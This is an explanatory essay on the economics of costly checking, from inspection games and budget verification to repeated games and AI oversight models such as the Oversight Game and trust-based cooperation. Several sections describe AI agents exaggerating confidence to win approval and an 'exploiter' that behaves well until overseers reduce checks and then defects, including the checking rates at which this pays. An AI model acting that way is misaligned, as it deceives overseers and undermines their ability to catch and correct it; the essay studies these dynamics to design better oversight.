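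The result is different if the follower can pay to see something it could not have predicted. Morgan and Várdy compare lobbying with a long jump, where the second jumper can see how far the first one jumped but not how hard she tried. The distance depends partly on luck, so the second jumper learns something from seeing the jump even if she already knows her rival's effort. If the cost of looking is low enough, the second jumper will look, and the first keeps the whole advantage of going first. The manager's budget is also worth looking at because it depends on a market his successor has not seen.

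Vardy's result for pure equilibria assumes the follower is certain what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that this is too strong for most real situations, because a follower will usually have some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that the leader's advantage also returns when players sometimes make mistakes, as in models where people choose better options more often than worse ones.

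However, when the follower has little doubt, checking is worth only a small fee. In the game between the two firms, a follower that is 95% sure of a large output gains 2 from checking in the other 5% of cases, so checking is worth 0.1 on average.

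## Can the partner be left to say when a check is needed?

The client could save on checks if the contractor told her which jobs needed one, but in the inspection game he has no reason to. A check costs him more than he saved if he used the bad cable, and gains him nothing if he used the good cable. If she took his silence as a sign of good work, he would cheat on every job. Requests can guide her checks only if he gains by asking in the cases she would want to check and does not gain in the others.

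### Limits with an escape clause

An agent may have reason to ask for a check if it can get him something he wants, such as a bigger budget. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an agent who knows the right level of spending but would like to spend more. The overseer cannot pay or fine him. She announces what he may spend without a check and what he may spend after one, and he decides whether to request a check. A check always reveals the right level.

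Suppose a division manager knows the right budget, θ, while the director at head office knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30. The manager wants to spend 2 more than θ, and the director's loss is the squared difference between the budget and θ. If she cannot check θ, her best rule is to let him spend up to 28. He then overspends by 2 whenever θ is below 26, and her loss averages about 3.5.

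Now suppose she can check at a cost of 1, in the same units as her loss. Under a *threshold with an escape clause*, the manager can spend up to a limit L without asking, or request a check and receive θ if it is above T. If the manager spends L whenever θ is below T, the best L is halfway between 10 and T. When θ equals T, her loss without a check should equal the cost of checking, so (T − L)² = 1. These two conditions give L = 11 and T = 12. Her loss falls to about 0.93, slightly less than the cost of 1 for checking every budget.

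If θ is 20, the manager asks for a check, because a check gets him 20 and the limit would leave him with 11. If θ is 11.5, he does not ask, even though he would like a budget of 11.5, because the rule allows him no more than 11 when a check finds θ at or below 12. The director learns from his silence only that θ is between 10 and 12, whereas the departing manager's successor could work out θ exactly from his budget.

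Halac and Yared prove that checking every budget is never best, however cheap checks are, and that when checks are cheap enough to be worth using, no rule does better than a threshold with an escape clause. Many real rules have this form. Companies let managers exceed a budget after headquarters has reviewed the project, and governments write emergency exceptions into their deficit limits.

The proof leaves out random checks. If the director could punish without limit, she could check a tiny fraction of budgets at random and get nearly perfect spending at almost no cost. A model with random checks therefore needs a cap on punishment, like the fine in the inspection game.

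### Why a costlier check may belong in the middle

If a check costs 5, checking the manager is worse for the director than letting him overspend by 2, which costs her 4. The best threshold with an escape clause is then worse than no checks. But she can still gain by requiring a check only for budgets in the middle. Suppose he may spend up to 18, or from 26 to 28, without asking, but needs a check for amounts between 18 and 26.

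| Right budget (θ) | What the manager does | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 16 | spends what he likes | θ + 2 |
| 16 to 20 | stops at the gap | 18 |
| 20 to 24 | requests a check | θ at first, then more, reaching 26 |
| 24 to 26 | spends what he likes | θ + 2 |
| 26 to 30 | stops at the upper limit | 28 |

When θ is between 20 and 24, checking raises her average loss from 4 to about 5.7, including the cost of checking. Her gain comes from unchecked managers with θ between 16 and 20. They used to spend up to 22 and now spend 18, which cuts her average loss on them from 4 to 1.3. Over all budgets, her loss falls from about 3.5 to 3.3.

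The manager stops at 18 because 26 is too much even for him. With θ at 19, he wants 21, which is closer to 18 than to 26. With θ at 23, he wants 25, so he would rather take 26 without a check than 23 after one. She has to promise him 24 to get him to ask for a check. If he always wanted more money, he would take the 28. Halac and Yared show that for such an agent, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever checks are worth their cost.

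### If the overseer can change her mind

Once a check has shown that θ is 23, the director would rather give the manager 23 than the 24 she promised. If he expects her to break that promise, he takes 26 and never asks for a check. She also has to turn down a manager whose θ is 19, although both of them would prefer 19 to 18.

Halac and Yared therefore consider an overseer who still carries out every check the agent requests, but can then revise how much the agent may spend. The overseer can no longer sustain checks in the middle, and a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever checks are worth using.

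The manager now decides how high θ must be before the principal checks. When a check costs her 1, a manager with θ at 11.5 will ask for one, because she will give him 11.5 once she knows θ. The managers who stay silent then have lower values of θ, so she lowers the limit, which leads more managers to ask. If asking is free for the manager, this continues until she checks every budget. If a check also costs him 1, the limit settles at about 10.2, and he asks whenever θ is above about 10.5. She then checks 98% of budgets instead of 90%. Halac and Yared suggest that she may want to make requests costly for him for this reason.

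### Asking where to check

An agent can also tell the overseer where to check. Suppose a client wants to buy one of 100 used generators. Each has a 1% chance of working. A working generator is worth 100 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and a test costs 1. If she picks a generator to test herself, she gains nothing on average from the test, so the best she can do alone is buy one untested, which is worth 1 on average. The contractor knows which ones work. If she asks him to propose one, tests it and buys it only if it works, she makes about 63 on average, because there is a 63% chance that at least one works. He may prefer a generator that earns him a commission, but he gets the commission only if the generator passes.

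*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) analyses a general version in which options can differ in their odds and in what they cost to check. The agent proposes one option, and the overseer checks it and accepts it if its value exceeds a threshold she announced in advance. This method can do badly when checks are expensive. If every generator were worth about 10 and a test cost 20, she should buy one without testing it. The paper therefore lets her use whichever of two methods has the higher expected value: checking the agent's proposal against the threshold, or taking the option with the highest average value unchecked.

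They prove that this gives her at least a third of what the best possible rule would, provided consulting the agent is free. Let A be the highest average value of any single option, and B the average value of the best option after subtracting the cost of checking it. No rule can earn more than A + B. Picking an option unchecked earns A, and the proposal method, with a suitable threshold, earns at least B/2. If the better of the two earns M, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so the best rule earns at most 3M. The guarantee improves to a half if every option costs the same to check.

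The guarantee holds whatever the agent's preferences are, so the overseer does not need to know them. But she has to know the odds for each option and keep to her threshold. The options' values also have to be independent of each other, and the agent has to know all of them. She still checks every proposal she accepts under this method, so the agent only saves her the search.

### An AI agent that acts or asks

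In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent is an AI system that has already learned to do a task and proposes each step. The AI either acts on its proposal or asks, and at the same time a human chooses either to trust it or to oversee. The human can replace the step or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees.

Their main guarantee is that if the AI does at least as well by acting as by asking at some point, the human does at least as well too. It compares the two choices at one point, with the human's behaviour held fixed, and it needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a *potential game*, in which each player's total payoff splits into a part they share and a part that the player's own choices cannot affect:

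AI's payoff = shared part + a term that depends only on the human's choices

human's payoff = shared part + a term that depends only on the AI's choices

When the AI switches from asking to acting, its payoff changes only through the shared part. The human's payoff changes by the same amount, plus any change in her own term. The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that her own term does not fall when the AI stops asking. If she learned something worth 3 to her each time the AI asked, her own term would fall by 3 when it acted without asking. If the switch also raised the shared part by 1, the AI would gain 1 and she would lose 2.

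The inspection game fails the first assumption, because a potential game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and the inspection game has none. Overman and Bayati present their assumptions as specifications for a designer, and the simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same payoff, which makes the guarantee true by definition. They also prove a weaker version for payoffs that are only nearly the same, but its bound can be loose. If each player's payoff may differ from the shared one by 0.1 per step, and each step's payoff counts 99% as much as the previous step's, the human could still lose up to 40 when the AI gains.

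Even with identical payoffs, the two players can fail to coordinate. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an unsafe step lowers the shared payoff by 50, while asking and overseeing each lower it by 0.1. The shared payoffs for a single dangerous step are as follows.

| | Human oversees | Human trusts |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | −0.2 | −50.1 |
| AI acts | −50.1 | −50 |

It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the AI to act and the human to trust it. If the human never oversees, asking only lowers the payoff by 0.1, and if the AI never asks, overseeing has no benefit. The second equilibrium is bad but fragile, because the AI gains from asking if the chance that the human will oversee exceeds 0.2%.

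In the simulation, the players reached the good outcome. Overman and Bayati trained an AI to cross a grid, then put lava on its route without retraining it. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way, so when it oversaw a step, it replaced the AI's choice with a random safe one. The AI and the human each started out intervening about half the time and learned separately. Within 2,500 rounds of training, unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening on 28% of steps.

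A second test used 144 tasks in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user wants to give guests access to a smart lock, and the assistant should ask who they are and how long they are staying. Language models played both roles and learned to coordinate at such points. No one has yet tested whether people would oversee in the same way.

### When a request is worth believing

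The players in the Oversight Game know the same facts, so the human learns nothing new about the proposal when the AI asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private information. The AI knows how good its proposal is, and the human knows how much she would mind each outcome.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is about to give way, and only the robot's sensors can detect this. Going ahead is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and stopping is worth 0. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and overseeing does not lower it.

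If the operator infers nothing from a request, she expects going ahead to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking would reduce the robot's payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot does not ask, and it brings the shelf down.

If she knows that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, she stops it when it asks. The robot estimates a 50% chance that she would mind a collapse, so asking when the shelf is unsafe is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. The shelf is unsafe 30% of the time, so the two of them gain an average of 96 per job compared with never asking.

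She can believe the request because she and the robot share the same payoff. If the shelf is sound, the robot would lose 100 by asking and risk losing the 430, so it has no reason to raise a false alarm. She can act on its requests even if some are mistaken. She should stop the robot whenever the chance of an unsafe shelf is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. If the robot always asks about unsafe shelves, a request raises that chance above 34% as long as the robot asks about fewer than 84% of the sound ones. If only 5% of shelves were unsafe, she should ignore its requests if it asked about more than 10% of the sound ones.

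An operator who starts out ignoring the robot's requests can learn to heed them over repeated jobs. She may become more suspicious after seeing enough accidents. The robot can also ask even though it expects her to ignore it, which loses 100 now but makes her more likely to oversee on the next job.

### When approval is worth something in itself

A robot that gained from finishing jobs, whatever happened to the shelf, would have a reason to keep quiet when a check was needed. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study this problem for an agent that reports how likely its action is to succeed. The overseer approves the action if the reported probability is high enough. Once the outcome is known, a *proper scoring rule* rewards the agent for accuracy, and this reward is highest on average when the agent reports what it believes. But the agent also benefits from approval,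 so it has a reason to exaggerate.

Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, an agent that believes an action will succeed with probability p but reports r loses (r − p)² on average compared with reporting p. Suppose the overseer gains 1 if an approved action succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so she wants to approve only when p is at least 0.8. If approval is worth 0.01 to the agent, it will exaggerate by up to 0.1 to get it. If she approves whenever the report is at least 0.8, an agent that believes 0.71 will report 0.8, and she will lose 0.45 on average.

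She can fix this by raising the threshold to 0.9. Agents that believe anything from 0.8 to 0.9 now report 0.9, while those below 0.8 would lose more by exaggerating than approval is worth to them. She approves exactly the agents she wants, even though a report of 0.9 no longer means that the agent believes 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a threshold exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, however beliefs are distributed among agents. The probability of approval can also rise gradually, if it rises steeply enough. In this example, a straight-line rise from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at 0.9 works as well as a sudden jump, but a gentler slope does not.

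The overseer does need to know how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth 0.0225 to the agent instead of 0.01, agents exaggerate by up to 0.15, so an agent whose belief is only 0.75 can pass the bar at 0.9. If approval is worth more than 0.04, no bar works, because an agent whose belief is just below 0.8 would gain by reporting complete certainty.

The scoring rule also works only if someone learns how the action turned out. The operator can see whether a shelf has collapsed, but the client cannot see the cable in her walls, so she could score the contractor's confidence only by opening them. If she opened one wall in four at random, his average penalty for exaggerating would be a quarter as large. He would then exaggerate by up to 0.2, and she would have to require a reported confidence of 1. If she opened any fewer, no threshold would work.

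## Can cooperation last if looking at the partner's last move costs something?

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so a player using it must first find out what that move was. Suppose two electricians co-own a firm and work at separate sites, so neither can see what the other does. Each week, each either works or shirks. *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2002) uses a similar partnership as an example. The firm earns 12 in a good week, which the partners split equally, and nothing in a bad one. A week is good with probability 5/6 if both work, 1/2 if only one does and 1/6 if neither does. A partner loses 4 in effort by working and 1 by shirking. If both work, each gets 6 × 5/6 − 4 = 1 on average, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way.

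| | He works | He shirks |
|---|---|---|
| She works | she 1, he 1 | she −1, he 2 |
| She shirks | she 2, he −1 | she 0, he 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which working is cooperation and shirking is defection. Each partner gains 1 by shirking, whatever the other does, but both do better if both work than if both shirk. At the end of each week, the partnership continues with probability δ. An accountant pays out the earnings only when the partnership ends, so neither partner can tell from the money what the other did.

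If each partner could see for free whether the other had worked, tit-for-tat could keep both working. If he shirked for one week, he would gain 1 that week, but she would shirk the next week, and he would get −1 instead of 1. He loses more than he gains if δ is above 1/2.

### Why cooperation unravels

Now suppose that finding out what the other partner did takes a visit to the other site, which costs c. If both partners play tit-for-tat and visit every week, each earns 1 − c. But she knows his strategy and knows that she worked last week, so she can predict that he will work this week. Since a visit would only confirm this, she does better to skip it and keep working, which earns her 1.

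He can work out that she has no reason to visit. If he shirks, she will not find out or retaliate, so he can get 2 every week instead of 1. She can foresee this, so she shirks too. Both end up shirking, neither visits, and each earns 0.

She will not pay anything for a visit that tells her nothing, so cooperation fails at a cost of 0.001 just as it does at 0.5. Harsher threats do not help, because even if the partners agreed to shirk forever after a single defection, nobody would be looking when it happened. *Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2003) shows that this argument is general. In any equilibrium where nobody randomises, the players never look, and they play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means they always defect.

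The argument depends on the visits being secret. If he could see whether she had visited, he could treat a missed visit as a defection and stop working. She would then pay c every week to keep him working, even though she learned nothing from the visits. Miyagawa and colleagues point out that it is hard to make looking visible to the partner when it means spying or taking a quick glance.

### When a visit is worth its cost

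She will pay for a visit only if he might have defected and she would act differently if she knew. Suppose she fears that he has stopped working for good. Every week that she works alone, she gets −1 when she could get 0 by shirking. If she would otherwise carry on for five more weeks, finding out now is worth 5 to her. With a probability p that he has defected and a visit that costs 0.25, she gains 5p − 0.25 on average. She should visit only if

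p ≥ 0.25/5 = 5%

This is the violation rate c/b from the inspection game, with b = 5, except that the benefit now comes from changing what she does next. So she will keep visiting only if he defects now and then, or at least leaves her in real doubt about whether he has.

But occasional defection is not enough to make a visit worthwhile. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, consider an equilibrium in which both players defect with some small probability, whatever has happened before. Because each player is willing to randomise, defecting is always one of her best moves. She could defect every week without visiting and do just as well, so she again gains nothing from a visit.

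Visits are worthwhile only if she strictly prefers to work in some weeks. But if he knows she is certain to work in those weeks, he has no reason to visit, and cooperation breaks down, starting with her. Economists have found several ways around this problem, each with different assumptions.

### Comparing accounts

Ben-Porath and Kahneman let the players make public announcements. Suppose the partners divide time into blocks of 100 weeks. At the start of a block, each secretly picks one week to visit the other and two weeks to shirk, and works in all the others. When the block ends, they simultaneously announce when they visited, what they saw and when they shirked. If their accounts conflict, both shirk forever.

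If he shirks in a third week, he gains 1, but there is a 1% chance that she visited that week and will contradict him. He will not risk it if the future of the partnership is worth more than 100 to him. If she skips her visit, she saves 0.25 but has to invent a report. She can say that she found him working in some week, but there is a 2% chance that it was one of the weeks he chose for shirking. Skipping the visit is therefore a bad idea if the partnership is worth more than just 12.5 to her.

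The planned shirking and the visits lower each partner's average payoff only slightly, from 1 per week under full cooperation to about 0.98. Over 100 weeks, each partner loses 4 from the other's two weeks of shirking, gains 2 from their own and pays 0.25 for a visit. If a visit cost 25, they could use blocks of 1,000 weeks, and the visits would cost only 0.025 per week. But an extra week of shirking would then carry a risk of only 0.1%, so the partnership would have to be worth more than 1,000 to deter it.

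They also have to be willing to pick their weeks at random. Each would prefer to visit late in the block, because a later cost counts for less, so the plan for the next block compensates each of them for the cost of visiting and shirking. This compensation is also why they each shirk twice. If he shirked only once and she happened to see it, she would know that he had worked in every other week. She could then safely claim to have visited in the first week and collect more compensation.

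Ben-Porath and Kahneman prove that with announcements like these, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. This result, which economists call a *folk theorem*, holds for any finite cost of looking, as long as the players' payoffs can vary independently. With three or more players, one other player watches each player. When two players' accounts conflict, nobody can tell who lied, so the players punish both and reassign the watching so that those two do not watch each other next.

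The same method can show whether an overseer carried out her inspections. Li (2012), in *A Folk Theorem with Virtually Enforceable Actions*, studies an overseer who either inspects or rests, and an agent who either works or shirks. Suppose an inspection finds good work 90% of the time if the agent worked and 20% if he shirked. If he always works, she can rest and randomly report good work 90% of the time, and nobody can tell the difference. But if he sometimes shirks and later says when, her invented reports will not match his account, because they will be equally favourable in the weeks when he worked and the weeks when he shirked.

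In one of Li's examples, the overseer must inspect between 49 and 51 times in 1,000 rounds, and the agent must work between 899 and 901 times. An overseer who inspects too rarely at first has to make up for it later. The small margin matters because if the agent had to work exactly 900 times, the overseer could predict his remaining rounds more and more accurately.

### Defecting on purpose

Without announcements, the players can use their actions to show what they know. In the 2003 paper by Miyagawa and colleagues, they have a third option, which for the electricians could be staying at home. Each player gets 0 if both stay at home and −1 if only one does.

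In a normal week, both partners visit, and each works with high probability and otherwise shirks. If exactly one shirks, both then stay at home just long enough to cancel the shirker's gain, about a week here, before going back to normal.

She now needs to visit to know whether to turn up next week. If he has shirked and she turns up, she gets −1 instead of 0. If he has worked and she stays at home, she gets −1 instead of 1, and he treats it as a serious breach and stays at home for good. A visit therefore saves her about 1 when he has shirked, so he has to shirk with a probability of at least about c for the visit to be worth its cost, c. If a visit cost 0.25, he would have to shirk about a quarter of the time, which would use up much of the benefit of cooperating. The theorem therefore covers only small costs.

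This method works only with the third option. If shirking were the only punishment, she could skip the visit and shirk next week, which would be the right move if he had shirked and no worse than working if he had not.

Miyagawa and colleagues (2008), in the published version of their folk theorem paper, allow any finite cost of looking and any number of actions from two up. But they assume that each player gets a weak clue, such as the partners' weekly earnings, about the others' actions without looking. In the equilibrium described in the 2004 version, a public lottery held after the players have acted decides whether everyone should look. Usually nobody does, so the average cost stays low even if the cost per look is high.

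After a round in which everyone should have looked, the lottery may pick one player for a test. She must answer with one action if a particular player cooperated and a different action if he did not, so she cannot be sure of the right answer unless she looked. The others expect her to answer correctly, so they have no reason to pay to see her answer. One of them, the referee, judges her answer from his free clue. In a later round, he chooses one of two actions to show whether he approves, and the others do pay to see his choice. His approval slightly raises her payoff over a long stretch of later rounds.

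For this to work, each player's action has to affect the clue that at least one other player receives, and no clue may completely rule out an action. Ben-Porath and Kahneman explain that a perfect clue would be a problem in their model, where free clues are optional, because a player could wait for one and report it without ever paying to look.

### Looking at the past later

So far, the partners have had only one chance to see what happened in a given week. But some evidence lasts. The cable in the client's walls will still be there in a year, so she can check an old job as easily as a new one.

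In *Repeated games with voluntary information purchase*, Flesch and Perea (2009) let players buy information about any past round at a fixed price, which can be arbitrarily high. Other players don't see the purchase. The main result is a folk theorem for at least three players with at least four actions each. The working paper version states it for Nash equilibria, which are less demanding than the equilibria in the other papers because they can depend on a threat that a player would not want to carry out.

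A simpler version is possible if a single payment reveals the whole record. Miyagawa and colleagues sketched one in 2003 that works even with two players and two actions. For example, the partners could work for 99 weeks without looking. In week 100, each could work with high probability and shirk otherwise, and then both pay to see the record. If looking costs 5, this averages 0.05 per week. Neither shirks in the first 99 weeks, because the other would see it in the record and end the partnership. Both have a reason to pay in week 100, because what happened that week determines whether they work or shirk next.

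### Randomising the visits instead of the work

In *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* (2018), Hino tries to sustain cooperation without announcements, free clues, later records or a third action. The players randomise whether they look at their partner's last move.

Either partner may shirk in the opening week. After that, she works every week while they are cooperating, but she visits him only in most weeks. If she visits and finds him working, she works again the next week, but if she skips the visit, she shirks from then on. He cannot see whether she visited. Even if he found her working last week, she may have skipped her visit and be about to shirk, so he has a reason to look again, and she has the same reason to look at him. Hino explains in a 2020 revision that this avoids the earlier problem because a player who has just seen her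 partner cooperate strictly prefers to cooperate, yet her partner still cannot be sure that she will.

Cooperation eventually ends in this equilibrium, because sooner or later somebody skips a visit. To limit the damage, very patient partners can treat their weeks as, say, 50 separate games, with the first game played in weeks 1, 51, 101 and so on. A skipped visit then ends cooperation in only one of the 50. Because each game's rounds are 50 weeks apart, later rounds also count for much less, so a breakdown many rounds ahead matters little now.

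Hino proves that the players can come as close as they like to the payoff from full cooperation if the cost of looking is low enough and they are patient enough. The proof also requires g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, to be larger than ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The chance of skipping a visit has to go up one week and down the next to keep the other partner indifferent, and these changes get smaller over time when g is larger than ℓ. The electricians do not meet this condition because their g and ℓ are both 1.

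Suppose instead that a partner who works alone gets −0.5, so that ℓ = 0.5. The 2018 proof then guarantees at least 90% of the payoff from full cooperation only if a visit costs less than about 0.00000000001, where a week of mutual cooperation is worth 1. A less cautious proof might allow a higher cost, but the theorem as it stands does not cover visits that cost 0.25.

The next table compares what each result needs. All of them also require patient players.

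| Result | What players have besides costly looks | Cost of a look | Smallest game covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman | public announcements and a public lottery | any finite cost | two players, two actions |
| Miyagawa and colleagues, 2003 | a punishment action and a public lottery | small | two players, three actions |
| Miyagawa and colleagues, 2008 | weak free clues and a public lottery | any finite cost | two players, two actions |
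| Flesch and Perea | past rounds for sale | any fixed cost | three players, four actions |
| Hino | nothing, but g must exceed ℓ | very small | two players, two actions |

### Would players find these equilibria?

The theorems prove that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that anyone would reach one, whether by agreement, trial and error, or competition between strategies in a population. Two electricians who both shirk and never visit are also in equilibrium under every set of assumptions in the table. A folk theorem allows almost every outcome between that one and full cooperation, so it cannot predict which the partners will get.

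The good equilibria require a great deal of coordination, while the bad one requires none. The partners have to agree on the length of a block, or on which action means "he worked" in a test, and in several of these models they cannot talk. They also have to randomise at the right rates, although, as in the inspection game, neither gains by getting their own rate right. A small error in one partner's rate changes the other's best choice. In the example where a visit cost 0.25 and was worth 5 if he had defected, she loses 0.05 per visit on average if he defects 4% of the time, so she should stop visiting. If he defects 6% of the time, she gains 0.05 per visit on average and should visit every week.

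The right rates also depend on how patient the players are, which neither may know exactly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that survive this uncertainty because the same strategies remain in equilibrium whenever the players are patient enough. This requirement makes it hard to get players to randomise, and it becomes more restrictive as their information about each other gets worse. The paper does not cover paying to look, but a similar difficulty is likely to arise when looking is costly and secret, because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then impossible unless somebody randomises.

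## How far can checking be cut after a good record?

A client who has opened the walls after several jobs and found good cable each time will probably open fewer walls in future. *Trust-based cooperation* turns that habit into a rule for repeated games. The rule requires far less coordination than the equilibria behind the folk theorems, because a player only has to keep a running count and occasionally check at random.

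Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, proposed the rule to model how people use software such as a shopping chatbot, which may recommend what suits the customer or what earns the shop the most. A player who follows it does three things:

1. She plays tit-for-tat and checks her partner's move every round, counting his cooperative moves minus his defections.
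2. When the count reaches a trust threshold θ, she cooperates every round and checks only with probability m.
3. If a check finds a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat, with a check every round, for the rest of the game.

Han and colleagues also designed a strategy called *trust-based defection* to exploit this rule. A player using it cooperates until the count reaches θ and then defects in every round. Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers stop watching closely.

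Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and a check costs c = 0.25. The threshold is θ = 3, and the checking rate after it is reached is m = 0.25. With a partner who always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player spends 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 on checks. A truster spends 0.75 in the first three rounds and an average of 47 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.94 in the rest, or about 3.7 in total.

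### What the exploiter earns

Let r be the number of rounds, T the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Mutual defection pays 0. Once the truster relaxes, the exploiter defects on her for an average of E rounds, up to and including the round in which a check catches it:

E = (1 − (1 − m)^(r − θ))/m

Perret and colleagues give the payoffs as averages per round. Over the whole game they come to

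exploiter's total = θ(1 − c) + T·E

truster's total = θ(1 − c) + S·E − c(r − θ − E)

With m = 0.25, E is 4. If T = 1.5, the exploiter earns 2.25 in the first three rounds and 6 in the next four. It then earns nothing, because both sides defect until the end. Its total is 8.25, while a partner who always cooperated would have earned 50.

The payoff matrix in the published version of the paper by Perret and colleagues covers five strategies. The next table gives the total payoffs over 50 rounds when T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Each cell shows what the row's strategy earns against the column's strategy.

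| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Truster | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | −25 | 50 | 50 | −20.5 |
| Always defect | 75 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 37.5 | −13 | 37.5 | 37.5 | −10 |
| Truster | 46.3 | −13 | 46.3 | 46.3 | −10.5 |
| Exploiter | 72.75 | −13 | 3.75 | 8.25 | 2.25 |

### The break-even checking rate

As m falls, the exploiter gets more rounds before a check catches it. It earns as much as an honest partner when 2.25 + 1.5E = 50, so E = 31.8 and m is about 1.8%. At that rate, the truster averages fewer than one check in the 47 rounds after she starts to trust. If T is 2, as it was for the two electricians, the break-even rate is 3.3%. Lengthening the trial period from θ = 3 to θ = 10 raises the rate only from 1.8% to 1.9%, because the exploiter behaves well for longer.

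These formulas treat every game as exactly 50 rounds long. In the model, the length is random, with a 98% chance of another round after each one, so a player can always expect an average of 49 more. A defection gains g = T − 1 = 0.5. If a check catches it, an exploiter that never cooperates again loses 49 future rounds worth 1 each. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if m is below 0.5/49, or about 1%. This is the rate m = g/f from the inspection game, with the value of the lost rounds replacing the fine f.

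Both figures apply only to an exploiter that keeps defecting. A partner who defects once and then cooperates again risks much less. If the truster checks that round, tit-for-tat makes her defect once in return. He gets −0.5 instead of 1 in the round when she retaliates, and then they cooperate as before. His loss is f = 1.5 instead of 49, so a single defection benefits him whenever m is below 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The truster's 25% is too low to stop him. To rely on a check every hundred rounds, she would have to end the cooperation permanently the first time she found a defection. None of the five strategies defects once and then returns to cooperating, and Perret and colleagues name more complex forms of deception as an important next step.

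The modelled exploiter also knows θ, which a real one might not. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for the truster and advise her not to reveal her threshold. Keeping it secret would catch exploiters who defect too early, but it would do little against a patient one, who can wait a few more rounds and lose only the extra gain from defecting in those rounds.

### Why the truster is tempted to stop

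With honest partners, a truster earns 46.3 and a player who always cooperates earns 50, so the truster, too, would gain by dropping her remaining checks. Against an exploiter, those checks raise her payoff from −20.5 to −10.5. Keeping them is therefore better only if exploiters make up more than 27% of the partners she meets.

Much of that cost comes from the third step of the rule. After catching the exploiter, the truster keeps paying to check in each of the remaining 43 or so rounds, which costs 10.75 in total, although she already knows what the result will be. A client who found cheap cable would more likely change contractors. If the truster instead defected from then on without checking, she would end with 0.25, and her checks would be worthwhile once exploiters made up 15% of her partners.

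Players in these models follow fixed rules instead of reasoning this way, and a rule spreads if its users earn more. Cooperation therefore doesn't unravel through the argument that ended it between the two electricians, but it can still unravel more slowly, because players can copy someone who never checks.

### Trust in a population

Both papers simulate a population of 100 players who play the repeated game with one another. From time to time, one player compares her average payoff per round with another's and copies that player's strategy with probability

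1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other player earns and β = 0.1. A player who sees someone earning 1 more per round copies him with a probability of 52.5%, so each decision is close to a coin toss. Very rarely, a player tries a strategy at random. The papers assume that this newcomer's strategy either takes over or disappears before the next newcomer arrives, and they measure the share of time that the population spends on each strategy.

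A newcomer with no advantage has a 1% chance of taking over the population. With the payoffs in the table, a player who always cooperates has a 2.7% chance of taking over a population of tit-for-tat players, because she saves 0.25 per round by not checking. Against trusters, she saves only 0.07 per round, and her chance is 1.4%. Once everyone cooperates without checking, a player who always defects has a 5% chance of taking over. A truster then has about a 1.3% chance of taking over the population of defectors. So cooperation comes and goes, but it lasts longer among trusters than among tit-for-tat players because trusters gain less by giving up checking.

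Han and colleagues used the electricians' payoffs, with T = 2 and S = −1. Trusters were the most common type when a check cost up to about 0.3. When checks were free, they shared the population with tit-for-tat, which declined quickly as the cost rose. When checks were expensive, most of the population always defected. Adding both the truster and the exploiter to the other three strategies raised cooperation even when a check cost about as much as cooperating.

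An intermediate checking rate worked best. Trusters who checked often wasted money, and those who checked too rarely let exploiters take advantage of them for a long time. Han and colleagues found that when trusters seldom checked and checks were moderately expensive, exploiters became the most common type. When checks were cheap but trusters seldom used them, cooperation was lower than it would have been without either trust strategy, because tit-for-tat players alone would have been careful enough.

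They also varied the stakes by multiplying every payoff except the cost of a check. In games of about 20 rounds, trusters did best at medium stakes. At a tenth of the normal stakes, defectors prevailed because checks cost too much relative to what cooperation was worth. At a thousand times the normal stakes, exploiters prevailed because the payoff from betraying a truster was huge and there were too few rounds to make up for it. In longer games, trusters remained the most common type even at high stakes. The truster in these simulations checks at the same rate whatever the stakes, whereas a real client would presumably check more carefully when the stakes are higher.

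### Easier games and honest mistakes

Two players don't always face a prisoner's dilemma. Perret and colleagues extended the model to two other games by varying T and S.

| Game | Payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T above 1, S below 0 | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift | T above 1, S between 0 and 1 | defect | cooperate |
| Stag hunt | T between 0 and 1, S below 0 | cooperate | defect |

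In the snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers. Each would like the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and neither gains by leaving a partner who stays.

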